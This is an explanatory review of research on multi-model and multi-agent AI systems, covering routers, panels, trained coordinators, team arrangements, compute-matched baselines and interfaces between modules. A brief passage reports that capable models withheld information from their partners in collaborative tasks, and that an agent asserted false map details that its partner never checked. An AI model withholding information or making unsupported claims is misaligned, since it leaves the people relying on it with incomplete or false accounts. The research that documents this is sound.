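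Chen concludes that the wording of a question gives little sign of which strong model will be right when they disagree. The routers were trained on at most 480 questions, so more data might help. A cascade has better information because it decides after seeing an answer. When Chen's cascade passed doubtful questions from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.8, it was 11.4 points more accurate than passing on the same number at random. The cascade mainly saves money, since a firm that can afford Opus for every question doesn't need it.

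Voting did worse than routing. Chen tried all 455 panels of three from the same 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored 2 points below the panel's best member on an easier mix of questions and 10 points below it on a harder test, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. But when three different models were about equally accurate, they beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

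Routing is central to expert orchestration, a proposal for systems that keep many expert models and direct each request to the most suitable ones. Philip Quirke, who is one of Fowler's co-authors, proposed it with others in 2025 as a way to make AI safer and more capable. *The Capability Frontier* comes mostly from researchers at Martian, a company that sells model routing. The paper's results show that existing models have complementary abilities, but Chen's results suggest that a router needs more than the text of the question to exploit them.

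### Merging research reports

OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, offers a panel with a judge under the name Fusion. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) tested it on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten areas, including law, medicine and finance. Each task has about 39 grading criteria, and a report loses points for errors such as dangerous medical advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every report three times.

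In May 2026, a panel of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 66.0 percent. On their own, GPT-5.5, the best single model, scored 60.4 percent and Opus scored 50.3. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 43.5 alone, left the panel at 65.9. Gemini raised the panel's score on academic questions by 2.4 points but lowered it on general knowledge by 2.7, so a weak member can lower a panel's score.

In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas reports results that OpenRouter published in June, including those for a panel made of two copies of the same model. Opus 4.8 wrote the final report for every panel in the table.

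| Setup | Score in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 69.0% |

(The scores involving Fable 5 cover only 93 tasks, because its content filters blocked the other seven.)

Fusing Opus with itself added 6.7 points over Opus alone. Two runs of one model search for different things and find different sources, so the judge has more information to use. Replacing the second copy with GPT-5.5 added another 2.1 points. About three-quarters of the two-model panel's gain therefore required no second model. The remaining quarter may not all come from using different models, since GPT-5.5 was also slightly better than Opus on its own. Fusion is good evidence for making several attempts and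 merging them, which a single model can also do.

The comparison also did not hold compute equal. The benchmark limited each model's tool calls, so a panel of two could do about twice as much searching as one model. Thomas suspects that Opus 4.8 would have scored higher with a higher limit. A fair test would give the single model the panel's whole budget and ask it to check and revise its report.

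Differences of a point or two mean little here, because some models' scores changed greatly between the two tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 40.6 percent in May to 60.3 in June, and Kimi K2.6 rose from 27.3 to 53.7. In May, a panel of these two and Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.8 percent, although none of them had scored above 42 alone. In June the same panel, with Opus 4.8 writing the final report, scored 64.7, only 4.4 points more than DeepSeek alone. So most of the panel's advantage in May could have come from a problem in that month's single-model runs.

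A smaller test used tasks that a computer can check. LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* compared Fable 5 alone with a panel of Fable 5, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on 21 Terminal-Bench tasks. The panel solved 14 and Fable 5 alone solved nine. The panel solved six tasks that Fable 5 missed and missed one that Fable 5 solved. If the two setups were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. The panel cost 36 percent more in total, and its typical response time at each step was 30 seconds, up from six. LiteLLM, which sells software for managing access to models, ran each setup only once and calls the result directional.

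### Systems built from contributed models

A panel could also include models from people who can't afford to train a frontier model. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 236 researchers to contribute models from their own work and received 61. They combined the best 32, which averaged about 5 billion parameters, in 14 ways, ranging from routing to merging weights.

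Across 15 benchmarks, the best combinations beat the strongest baselines by up to 15.42 percent. They beat Llama 3.1 405B by an average of 17 percent, even though Llama has 2.4 times as many parameters as all 32 contributed models together. Some combinations needed more computation than a call to Llama, but Feng and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they gave Llama extra computation to match.

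Routing was among the weaker methods, and its performance could fall as the pool grew, because choosing among 32 models is harder than choosing among four. The three best methods all trained the contributed models further. One of them, model swarms, adjusted the weights to improve scores on practice questions from the same benchmarks. The off-the-shelf Llama model had no such training, so part of the lead probably comes from the extra training rather than from modularity.

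The combined systems also solved more than 15 percent of the problems that every individual model failed, which a router can't do. Some of the correct answers on multiple-choice questions could be lucky guesses.

Most of the contributed models date from around 2024, and Feng and colleagues chose baselines from the same period. That makes the comparison fair, but it leaves open whether a pool of small models could compete with a frontier model from 2026. The approach also benefits contributors, who can add a model that reflects their own language or priorities and withdraw it later. Withdrawing a model is straightforward when the system calls the original models, but harder with methods such as model swarms, which first train copies of one 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the contributed models and then combine the copies.

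### Training a small model to coordinate

An ordinary router picks one model for each question. Researchers at Sakana AI have trained coordinators that can also ask one model to plan, another to carry out the plan and another to check the result. The table shows how four of these coordinators work.

| Coordinator | What it reads | What it decides | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRINITY | The question and all earlier turns | One model and its role for the next turn | 1 for a correct final answer, otherwise 0 |
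| Conductor | The question | Up to five subtasks, a model for each, and which earlier results that model may read | 0 for an unreadable plan, 0.5 for a readable plan with a wrong answer, 1 for a correct answer |
| Fugu | The request and the work so far | One model for the next step | 1 for a completed task, otherwise 0, after initial training on each model's success rates |
| Fugu-Ultra | The request and the conversation so far | A plan like the Conductor's | The same as for the Conductor |

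In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built their coordinator from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They use the model's internal vector instead of its text, and a small added layer turns that vector into scores for seven models and three roles. A thinker suggests a plan, a worker carries it out, and a verifier accepts the answer or asks for a revision. The process stops when a verifier accepts or after five turns.

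Training the coordinator changes fewer than 20,000 numbers. Xu and colleagues made about 32 slightly different versions of it at a time, tested each on 16 runs, and blended the best into the starting point for the next round. This worked better than reinforcement learning, because a single right-or-wrong result contains very little information about how to change any one number.

On four benchmarks, TRINITY made an average of 21.9 percent fewer errors than the second-best method. It also beat single models given five times the usual token limit, a reasonable comparison because TRINITY can make five calls. On three of the four benchmarks, it came close to the score of an oracle choosing among the models' individual answers. Chen's routers fell far short of that, but they had to choose once, from the question alone. TRINITY can take a first attempt into account, have another model check it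 and request a new one, so some of its success comes from extra work on each question as well as from choosing the right model.

The Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model from Nielsen and colleagues, writes its plans as text. For one programming problem, it assigned model 2 to devise an efficient way to count certain stretches of a list, then assigned model 0 to implement the method in Python with access to model 2's answer. During training, the Conductor wrote several plans for each question, and reinforcement learning made those that scored above their average more likely. Training took only 960 problems, probably because the models it directs could already do most of what the problems required.

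Across seven benchmarks, the Conductor averaged 77.3 percent, compared with 74.8 percent for GPT-5, the best model in its pool. Its largest lead over the best single model was on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 87.5 percent to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84.8. The single models had no limit on how long they could reason but gave only one answer. In a separate test, the Conductor also beat single models that had five chances to revise their answers.

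Sakana launched the products Fugu and Fugu-Ultra in June 2026. To train Fugu, the company first measured how often each available model solved each problem in a large set. If one model succeeds nine times out of ten and another three times, training on these results pushes Fugu towards the better one without ruling out the other. Sakana then refined Fugu on long programming tasks, using an evolutionary method like TRINITY's. The following table compares both products with the best of three leading models in their pool (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

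| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra beat all three models on seven of the 11 benchmarks in Sakana AI's report, tied with two of them on another and lost to at least one on the remaining three. Fugu's result on SWE-Bench Pro is odd, because a router that sent every task to Opus should have scored about 69. Test conditions may explain this. Sakana ran its own products with a minimal set of tools, while most of the single models' scores came from their developers, who may have used better tools. If so, the table understates what the coordinators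 can do. But Fugu-Ultra can make several model calls where a single model makes one, and the scores aren't adjusted for this.

Fugu-Ultra and three single models, all given the same tools, each ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra finished with an average loss of 0.9774, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model. This difference is smaller than the variation among Fugu-Ultra's three runs.

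Fugu's result on Terminal-Bench shows how a coordinator that picks one model at a time can beat every model in its pool. Fugu can choose again at each step. It often used GPT-5.5 to build a program and then switched to Opus 4.8 to fix a difficult bug. The finished program combined work from both models, so the ceiling of 1 − β for complete answers doesn't apply.

OpenRouter and Sakana both profit if customers prefer combinations to single models, and neither company's test includes the strongest single models of late 2026. Sakana's launch post, *Sakana Fugu*, rates Fugu-Ultra as equal to Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, which were not in its pool. The technical report describes the programming gains as about as large as those from a new model generation. The next generation of single models could therefore catch up, much as OpenAI's o3 overtook the contest specialist built on o1.

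Unlike that specialist, a coordinator can add the new model to its pool. In OpenRouter's June test, GPT-5.5 gained 7.6 points from joining a panel with Opus 4.8, while the stronger Fable 5 gained 3.7 from joining one with GPT-5.5. This is a single comparison, and the scores cover slightly different sets of tasks, but it fits the expectation that a panel adds less when one member is much stronger than the others. For a router, the gain depends on how often the new model fails on a question that an older or weaker one gets right.

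## Dividing one task among several agents

Instead of asking several models the same question, a coordinator can give each one a different part of the job. The models usually work as agents, which means that each runs in a loop: it chooses an action, such as a web search, reads the result and then chooses the next action. Suppose an investor wants to know whether to buy shares in a small manufacturer. The work might go like this:

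1. The coordinator splits the question into parts that agents can investigate at the same time, such as the company's official filings, recent news about it and the state of its factories.
2. It writes a brief for each subagent (an agent that works on one part), covering what to find, which tools to use and what to return.
3. Each subagent works in its own context, the text that a model can read while it works, and sends back a short report.
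4. The coordinator compares the reports, asks for more work if they conflict, and writes the answer.

The subagents can finish sooner than one agent doing everything in turn, and none of them has to keep all the documents in its context. But each subagent leaves most of what it read out of its report. If the news agent finds a lawsuit that makes one line of the accounts look suspicious, the filings agent will recheck that line only if it receives the warning.

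### Five arrangements compared

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising the work:

- A single agent does everything in one context.
- Independent agents work without any contact, and the system puts their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them.
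- In a decentralised team, the agents read one another's work and debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents can also send some messages directly to one another.

The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two of the six benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. In the main experiment, every agent in a team was a copy of the same model. All the arrangements had the same tools, instructions and cap on total steps, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows average success rates for three of the arrangements.

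| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information online) | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
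| Terminal-Bench (typing commands into a computer) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

On financial analysis, the centralised team's success rate was 80.8 percent higher than the single agent's. These tasks are easy to divide because one agent can read filings while another reads the news. The single agent had to search one source at a time and covered less material.

In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before, and every kind of team did worse than the single agent. Independent agents did worst, with a success rate 70.0 percent lower than the single agent's. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory, which all of them could already see, and a third craft the wall.

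Decentralised teams did best on office tasks (66.4 percent) and online searches (34.7 percent), though by small margins. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, so the kind of task mattered much more than the decision to use a team.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the 260 results. It suggests that extra agents lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, because there is less to gain and coordination still adds overhead. This rule held in 15 of 16 cases on the two software benchmarks. But the threshold is less precise than it looks. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent already scored 62.9 percent. The 45 percent figure also depends on an estimate that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After allowing for having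 only six benchmarks, Kim and colleagues describe the effect behind the threshold as a tendency.

The statistical model also has modest predictive power, explaining about 37 percent of the variation in performance (R² = 0.373) on results held back from the fitting. A much simpler version using only the language model's general capability and the numbers of tools and agents explains 36 percent. The full version picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the held-back configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data. It predicts success rates poorly on benchmarks left out of the fitting.

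The study also reports error amplification, an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the record of each run. It was 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for centralised teams, whose coordinator checks the work. This measure doesn't count wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63 percent of tasks and single agents on 53 percent, a ratio of only about 1.2. Central checking did catch some mistakes. The rate at which agents overlooked a fact they had already established was 8.3 percent in centralised teams and 24.1 percent among independent agents.

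### Separating teamwork from extra computation

The arrangements used different amounts of computation even though the number of steps was capped. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues describe all the systems as matched for reasoning tokens. However, they also report that the single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the centralised team, although the two succeeded almost equally often (46.6 and 46.3 percent of the time). These figures imply that the team used about three times as many tokens. The teams' losses in Minecraft are therefore convincing, because they came despite using more tokens, but the extra tokens could explain some of the teams' gain on financial analysis.

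In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proposes a vote among many answers from a single model as a fairer baseline. Researchers can credit a gain to teamwork only if the single model has at least as large a budget as the team. They can rule out a gain if the single model matches the team on the same budget or a smaller one.

Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and from the second round on, each agent reads the messages that the others wrote in the previous round. The debate uses as many tokens as

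$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers. Here $r$ is the share of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes itself, with the question and instructions making up the rest.

For five agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, the agents make 5 × 2 = 10 calls, each of which costs as much as one independent answer. In the second round, each of the five agents also reads four messages, or 20 in total. Each message is half as long as a full call, so the reading costs as much as another 10 answers. The debate therefore costs as much as 20 independent answers, and a third round would raise this to 35. Comparing it with one answer gives the debate 20 times the budget, and even a vote among five answers has only a quarter of the debate's budget. (The formula counts all tokens equally. Because companies usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for those it writes, the difference in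 money would be smaller.)

This choice of baseline can reverse a result. In a study by Choi and colleagues that *PACE* re-examines, a debate among five agents was right 71.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 67.0 percent for a single answer. But a vote among the agents' first-round answers, given before they had read one another's messages, was right 74.7 percent of the time, so the discussion made the group less accurate.

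Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies covering 516 team configurations. The teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they no longer did better when the baseline was a vote among several answers.

The average of −0.042 doesn't show how often teams fail in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. Most of the comparisons also didn't match the resources used by the votes to those used by the team. Where researchers matched a resource, the difference shrank to −0.012, but that figure comes from only two studies. The audit includes Kim and colleagues' results for the two software benchmarks but leaves out financial analysis, where teams did best, and Minecraft, where they did worst.

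*PACE* reports a new experiment in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and scored 56.7 percent. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1 percent with about 30 percent fewer tokens, though the difference in accuracy is within the statistical uncertainty. The debating agents all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent answers.

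The same paper gives a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose each round of discussion corrects 20 percent of the agents that are wrong and misleads 10 percent of those that are right. Accuracy then moves towards 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67 percent, whatever it was at the start. A group that starts at 50 percent rises to 55 after one round, while a group that starts at 80 falls to 76. This would produce something like Kim and colleagues' threshold, with discussion helping weak groups and harming strong ones. However, the calculation assumes that the number of other agents that are right doesn't affect how likely an agent is to change its answer.

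### When agents can learn from one another

There is also a general argument that agents with the same evidence cannot create information by talking. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write $Y$ for the correct answer, $C$ for everything a single agent can read and $M$ for the messages that a team produces from $C$. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, gives

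$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The messages can't reveal more about the answer than the material they came from. An ideal single agent therefore does at least as well as the team, because it could write the same messages itself and then answer as the team would have done.

*PACE* extends this to agents that each hold some private evidence. If their combined private evidence adds no information about the answer beyond what they already share, no conversation between them can add any either. This condition has to hold for the combined evidence, not just for each agent's piece. If three agents each hold one random bit and the answer is the parity of all three, any two bits give no information about the answer, but all three determine it.

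The argument assumes a reader that makes perfect use of all the information it is given, with unlimited computation and no outside feedback. Real models don't meet these conditions. A sudoku's clues determine its solution, so writing in the grid adds no information, yet most people can't solve one without writing in it. The theorem therefore doesn't rank a debate against a vote or a longer chain of thought. It also leaves open whether teams can do better by using more computation, by handling a context that one agent reads badly, or by pooling evidence that no single agent has. An outside check, such as running a program to test it, can also add information, but a single agent can use one too.

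Tran and Kiela tested the role of computation on questions that require linking several facts, such as where a particular film's director was born. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning. In a sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

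| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams led only at the lowest cap, which Tran and Kiela consider too small for useful reasoning. At higher caps, the single agent beat the sequential team, and the debate team nearly caught up with it. The systems could use less than the cap, and in a closer analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team used about twice as many thinking tokens as the single agent. It was right on 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, but wrong on 124 that the single agent got right. The team considered more possibilities and drifted from the question more often.

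To test what happens when an agent can't use its context well, Tran and Kiela corrupted the text. The single agent did better when 30 percent of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the sequential team did better at 70 percent. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences never gave the team a clear advantage. A team can therefore help when the text is badly corrupted, but this is weak support for the common argument that teams cope better with long documents, because the single agent still did better when the added sentences made the context longer.

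### The cost of dividing the evidence

Agents with different evidence can benefit from sharing it, but they often fail to do so. In a test from *PACE*, five agents, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, chose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favored a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favored the right one. A single agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time. When the evidence was divided, the agents chose correctly 7.7 percent of the time by voting without discussion and 18.2 percent of the time by debating, both below the 25 percent expected from guessing. All five agents mentioned both of their further criteria in only 6 percent of cases. The improvement from debating may not come from shared evidence, because the agents scored 24.8 percent when they received messages about unrelated questions.

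Sun, Wang and colleagues (*The Collaboration Tax*, 2026) tested how well 11 models, including stronger ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solve puzzles when the evidence is divided between two agents. The 32 puzzles, such as finding a route through a maze, were designed to be easy for a single agent. In one condition, a single agent saw the whole puzzle and could revise its answer once. In the other, two copies of the same model each saw part of the puzzle and could exchange up to 50 messages. The collaboration tax is the single agent's score minus the pair's.

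The weakest models lost about half their solo performance when they had to work in pairs, and stronger models lost less. For every model, the loss was greatest on spatial puzzles, smaller on questions about relationships, and smallest on puzzles with constraints, such as assigning people to seats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better as pairs on the constraint puzzles, perhaps because the conversation gave them more chances to work on the problem.

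Sun and colleagues found four common faults in the conversations. Agents made claims that neither agent's evidence supported, didn't ask for facts they lacked, didn't combine the two views before deciding, and accepted a proposed answer without reworking it. In one maze, an agent swapped the rows and columns of its map and reported walls that weren't there. Its partner never questioned them, so the agreed route was based on a false map. Adding instructions against all four faults recovered about 38 percent of the tax without retraining, which suggests that part of the tax comes from poor communication that designers can improve.

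Better models alone may not solve the problem. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 percent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. The problem also occurs in practical work. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models did worse together than one did alone.

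The collaboration tax is the performance lost by dividing work that one agent could have done. It is a good reason not to split a small puzzle between two agents, but sometimes using a single agent isn't an option. For example, two hospitals that can't legally pool their records could still let their agents exchange conclusions. The useful comparison is then with either agent working alone from its own records, and the pair could easily do better than that even if it did much worse than one agent with all the records would.

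### Teams with different members

These results weaken the idea that adding agents reliably improves performance. They are less informative about the modularity hypothesis, because most of the agents were copies of one general model. A copy told to act as a financial analyst has the same weights as one told to act as a lawyer. Such a team has to coordinate but gains no specialist knowledge, so these studies mainly measure the overhead of coordination. To be worthwhile, specialists would have to add more than that overhead takes away.

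Mixing models isn't enough to improve results. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on online searches. Centralised mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2.0 points above them. Sun and colleagues paired GPT-5, which scored 93.2 percent without a weaker partner, with GPT-4.1 nano, which scored 35.2 percent. Together they scored 70.6 or 75.6 percent, depending on which model spoke first. A weak partner with no special knowledge mostly adds mistakes. The order can matter more than it did for this pair. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), an earlier study of mazes, letting the stronger model start recovered most of the loss.

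Models that developers call specialists may not have special knowledge. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) found that they typically did no better in their own subjects than general models with the same architecture. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid to carry out steps of a financial task, and those with a few tools kept winning work over an agent that had every tool. This suggests that narrow instructions can be useful, but an agent can win a bid without making the whole system more accurate than a single agent with the same budget.

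Dividing a task into specialist roles also requires a capable model. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) compared a single agent with a team whose members had different instructions. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the team did better in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. With the much smaller Ministral-3-14B, the team did worse in all six. The smaller models often struggled to write useful instructions for their specialists. Kim and colleagues' threshold suggests that weak models may have the most room to improve, but they may still be unable to organise a team.

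Ghosh and Chakraborty (2026), in *Route, Communicate, and Reason*, built teams of agents from three different small models. Their system, GRADE, learns which agents to consult and which of them should read one another's messages. It scored 78.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 67.3 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger general model. GRADE used about 17 billion parameters per question on average, counting a model once for each agent that ran it. That is less than a quarter of the larger model's 72 billion.

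This is one of the better results for modular systems, but it has several possible explanations. Ghosh and Chakraborty trained GRADE to answer correctly, while the larger model had no such extra training. A rival system with a trained coordinator and four copies of one 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.4 percent, compared with 44.1 percent for a single copy. Most of the improvement over a single small model therefore didn't require different models. The rival also beat GRADE on competition mathematics, by 27.2 to 25.3 percent. GRADE's team consists of general models from different developers, so the experiment tests variety more than specialist knowledge.

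Medicine provides a clearer case of real specialists. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined general language models with specialist models that analyse particular kinds of medical data. On three clinical decision tasks, the combination did significantly better than either type of model alone. If a specialist detects something in a scan or recording that the general model misses, it gives the general model new evidence. But running both takes more computation than running either one, so the comparison doesn't show how much the general model would have gained from more computation.

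Using different models for different roles can also make a team cheaper without making it more accurate. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a search system in which one agent checks the work, a second searches and a third writes the answer. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter models used for searching and writing with 3-billion-parameter ones left performance almost unchanged and cut the cost by 41.8 percent. A single agent might be cheaper than either team, though.

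A better test would give an agent a real specialist and let the agent decide whether to use it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) proposes such a test, which measures how much of the gap between a general model and a specialist the agent closes. If the general model scores 40 percent alone, the specialist scores 80 and the agent with access to both scores 70, the agent has closed 75 percent of the gap. In some tasks, general models already outperform the specialist, so the agent should decline to use it.

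To test the capability claim, researchers would also need to run the general model without the specialist on the same total budget. The comparison between AlphaProof Nexus and its simpler version came close to this, and the full system's only advantage was a lower cost on the hardest problems.

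## What modules pass to one another

A specialist helps the rest of a system only if its findings get through the interface. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading model finds a shadow in a patient's right lung. The shadow is 8 millimetres across at its widest, and the model estimates a 70 percent chance that it is a nodule (a small lump). The patient moved during the scan, so one edge is blurred. A general model must choose the next step, and the scan-reading model could pass it the finding in four ways.

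| Interface | What the scan reader sends | What gets lost | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | "Small nodule in the right lung, follow-up advisable" | The size, the 70 percent and the blur | Any person and any language model |
| Structured data | `{"finding": "nodule", "side": "right", "size": 8, "confidence": 0.7}` | The blur, which has no field | Programs, and people who know what the fields mean |
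| Symbolic contract | The same fields with stated units and definitions, plus a record of which rules applied | The blur, unless the contract includes it | The same programs and people, and an auditor |
| Internal vectors | Tens of thousands of numbers for each token | Possibly very little | Only a model with the same or specially matched vectors |

Ordinary language is the most flexible of the four and also the vaguest. The scan reader could have mentioned the 70 percent and the blur, but nothing required it to. One model might also use "small" for 3 millimetres and another for 15 millimetres.

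### Fixing what a field means

Structured data removes some of this vagueness, and two protocols now standardise much of that data. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects models to tools and data. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts, so a model can call it without custom code. Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents describe their abilities to one another and exchange tasks and results.

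Both protocols specify the format of a message but leave the meaning of most fields to whoever builds the modules. In the example, `size` could be in millimetres or centimetres. `confidence` could be the chance that the shadow is a nodule, the chance that it is cancer, or a raw score that nobody has compared with real outcomes. A general model that assumes the wrong meaning will misread a valid message.

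Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose a stricter interface called a symbolic seam, a checkpoint that every message between two modules has to pass. They write it as

$$\phi: T_{\text{in}} \times C^{(v)} \to T_{\text{out}} \times \text{Status} \times \text{Trace}$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the kinds of message allowed in and out, and $C^{(v)}$ is version $v$ of a set of rules. The status reports the result of the check, and the trace records the rule version and the evidence.

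For the scan, the contract could replace `size` with `longest_diameter_mm` and define `confidence` as the chance that a radiologist will confirm the nodule. It could also require these confidence values to be calibrated, so that radiologists confirm 65 to 75 percent of findings sent with a confidence of 0.7. If version 12 of the hospital's rules refers every nodule of at least 6 millimetres to a specialist, the software at the seam between the modules refers this patient and records why.

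Interfaces between modules are also meant to let developers update one module without breaking the others. If the hospital lowers its threshold to 5 millimetres, it issues version 13 of the rules without retraining any model. If it buys a new scan reader, its engineers test that model against the contracts for its input and output and don't change the rest of the system.

This is a design proposal without measurements. Schuler and colleagues acknowledge that a seam makes the declared interface checkable but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning that follows is sound. The check also covers only what somebody thought to declare. A new scan reader could satisfy every definition and still miss more nodules near the heart than the old one did. Nobody can check the calibration rule on a single message, so the hospital would first have to collect outcomes from hundreds of patients.

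### Whether different models can share vectors

The fourth interface passes a transformer's KV cache instead of fields. For every token, each layer of the transformer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens use when they attend to that one. The KV cache stores these vectors. A second model that receives the cache can attend to the first model's tokens as if it had processed them itself. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the cache holds about 74,000 numbers per token, whereas a token of text carries at most about 17 bits.

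Passing vectors between modules is difficult because, as with merging weights, the positions in a vector have no fixed meaning. Researchers have several ways to get around this.

Model stitching is one way to test whether one network can use another's vectors. Researchers take the first layers of network A and the last layers of network B, freeze both, and train a small layer between them. In the simplest version, this layer computes $h_B = M h_A + c$, where $h_A$ is A's vector, $h_B$ is the vector that B receives, and training sets the matrix $M$ and the vector $c$. If the combined network does nearly as well as B, then A's vectors contain the information B needs in a form that a simple conversion can recover. The connecting layer has to be small because a large one could learn to do the task itself.

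In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with caches, training a small network to convert the cache of Qwen3-4B for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The converted vectors fell within part of the region that the small model's own caches occupy, but that didn't make them usable on their own. When Fu and colleagues replaced a model's own cache with a converted one, the model averaged 20.7 percent on four multiple-choice benchmarks, less than the 25 percent expected from guessing. When they combined the two caches, it averaged 44.9 percent.

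Another method describes each item by its similarity to a fixed list of reference items $a_1, \dots, a_k$:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e(x), e(a_1)), \dots, \cos(e(x), e(a_k))\big)$$

Here $e(x)$ is a model's vector for item $x$, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the reference items are "dog", "car" and "apple", the word "wolf" might become (0.8, 0.1, 0.2). If a second model has learned the same arrangement of words but rotated, the numbers in its vectors are different but the angles between them are the same, so it also describes "wolf" as (0.8, 0.1, 0.2). The two models only have to agree on the list of reference items. The method works less well the more they disagree about which things are alike.

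Both methods require running the same items through both models, but translation without paired examples does not. It resembles lining up two unlabelled maps of the same cities by matching the distances between cities. Researchers train a translator so that a second network can't distinguish its output from the target model's real vectors, similar items stay similar, and translating a vector into the target model's space and back returns the original. This can work only if the two models' vector spaces have roughly the same shape.

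The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. The original evidence was that more capable models had more similar representations.

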